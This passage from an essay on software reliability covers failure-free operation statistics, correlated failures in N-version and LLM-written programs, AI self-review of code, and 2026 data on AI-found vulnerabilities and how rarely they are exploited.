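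The test runs must also resemble real use, and the rule is of little use for vulnerabilities because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. An attacker would first try `' OR '1'='1`, which customers might never type in a million account lookups.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, ask what a period of failure-free operation implies about the future. For an observer with no other information about the program, they calculate the chance that it will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure as

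*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it runs another 1,000 without failing is 50%, and the chance that it runs another 9,000 is 10%. Good evidence about how developers built the program can raise these figures, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that such evidence seldom justifies very high confidence.

Finding and fixing flaws also gets slower as the remaining ones get rarer. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. If the software ran continuously on 10,000 machines, each of those faults would still cause an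 error about twice a year.

Adequately testing life-critical software may take longer than anyone can wait. Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average to appear. Most business software doesn't need to be nearly as reliable, and ordinary testing can confirm less demanding failure rates.

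Strictly speaking, every change to a program weakens the evidence from earlier runs, because the change may introduce a new fault. Teams that use AI to merge several times as many changes have less time to build up evidence about each version. This would be true even if AI-written changes were no more likely to contain faults than human-written ones.

The number of remaining flaws may also be the wrong thing to estimate. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) argues that users care about their chance of encountering an undiscovered defect. A thousand faults that almost nobody triggers could do less harm than one on the sign-in page. But the importance of a security flaw depends on whether an attacker can find a way to trigger it.

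### Programs that fail together

Engineers sometimes guard against hidden faults by having several teams write the same program separately and using the answer most versions give. If three versions each fail on one run in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about 3 runs in a million.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts the experiment, in which 27 students at two universities separately wrote versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

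Programs can fail on the same inputs even when their programmers didn't copy one another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent program, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed an entry test of 200 random cases. The researchers then ran those 48 on a million more cases, and 21 failed at least once. The worst failed on about 1% of the cases, which is within the 1.5% bound that the 3/*n* rule gives after 200 passed cases. Another 18 failed between 100 and 1,000 times. A program that fails 400 times in a million has only about an 8% chance of failing the 200-case entry test.

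Two or more programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with the 115 such inputs expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometry error. To decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie nearly in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

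Using different agents reduced shared failures only a little. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same agent, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents. Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. These figures all come from a single task whose specification is ambiguous in places, so some shared failures are differences of interpretation.

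In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied programs that twelve models wrote for 224 programming problems, considering only those that had passed three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, 72% did.

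Programs by the same model shared more failures than programs by different models. Nogueira and colleagues had five programs vote and measured the gain in reliability as a share of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. The share was 44% with a mixture of models and 24% when one model wrote all five programs. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, which fits with the nearly identical wrong patches that some models write on repeated attempts.

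The researchers excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for the models, so these figures may not apply to everyday programming. Neither experiment had people and models write the same programs under the same conditions. There is good evidence that programs by one model share more flaws than programs by several models, but no good evidence that AI-written programs share more flaws than human-written ones.

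Shared mistakes could also weaken AI code review. Suppose the writer of a change catches 80% of its flaws before submitting it, and a reviewer also catches 80% of the flaws in any change. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the writer's, 4% of the flaws get through. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 20% get through, because the review catches nothing new.

The limited evidence suggests that a model can detect some of its own mistakes. When Blain and Noiseux asked five models to review 89 of their own flawed programs for vulnerabilities, the models identified 70 as vulnerable. But the test included no sound programs, so a model could have scored 100% by calling everything vulnerable. Llama 3.3 identified 14 of its 17 flawed programs in that test, but in the test by Dai and colleagues it flagged all 42 programs, half of them sound. Qwen2.5, the other model in the Dai test, flagged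 20 of the 21 vulnerable programs and 18 of the 21 sound ones. Neither study compared a model's review of its own code with an unrelated model's review of the same code.

### Old flaws that AI tools found in 2026

AI tools that detect flaws also changed what people know about human-written software. *AI finds plenty of security flaws, but almost none of them get exploited* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 registered vulnerabilities that people found with AI help in the first half of 2026. The count doesn't show how old the flaws were or who wrote the code. But much of the software where AI tools found flaws that year, such as PHP, is older than coding agents, so people probably wrote most of the faulty lines.

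Many of these flaws had survived tests, reviews and perhaps years of use. Earlier counts of flaws in human-written code left them out, but they belong in the human baseline. Suppose a scanner finds 12 flaws per thousand changes in AI-written code and 8 in human-written code, a ratio of 1.5. If a better detector finds 20 more per thousand in each, the ratio falls to about 1.1. If it finds 40 more in the AI-written code and 20 more in the human-written code, the ratio rises to about 1.9. Finding many old flaws in human-written code doesn't show which kind of code has more flaws.

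If developers run these tools before release, the catch rate *c* should rise for all code and the hidden share should shrink. But a detector based on a language model may miss some of the mistakes that similar models make when they write code. If so, the catch rate would rise more for human-written code.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, produced more than 23,000 findings, but Joos reports only 126 published entries and one confirmed attack. Some of the other findings may be duplicates or false positives, and others may be waiting for a fix. Companies also fix some flaws in their online services without registering them.

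Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that become public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), new monthly CVE entries rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed that year.

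VulnCheck's figure for AI-found flaws is higher than 0.23%, at 14 of the 1,061 (1.3%), but VulnCheck found about the same rate for vulnerabilities in general. The difference therefore probably comes from different ways of counting, not from AI-found flaws being more dangerous.

Google rated AI-found flaws as more serious than other flaws. Half of them could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google's researchers think this is largely because research teams direct their AI tools at important systems. In one case, attackers began exploiting an AI-found flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software within four days of its disclosure.

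A low exploitation rate means the average harm per flaw (*h*) is much lower than the worst cases suggest, but total harm may not be falling. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two-thirds. Some flaws disclosed in 2026 had been public for only a few weeks, and attackers may yet exploit them.

The rate also covers only detected attacks on registered flaws. It leaves out most flaws in private software, like the shop's default key. It leaves out silent errors too, such as a wrong price or an empty list, because these can do harm without an attacker.
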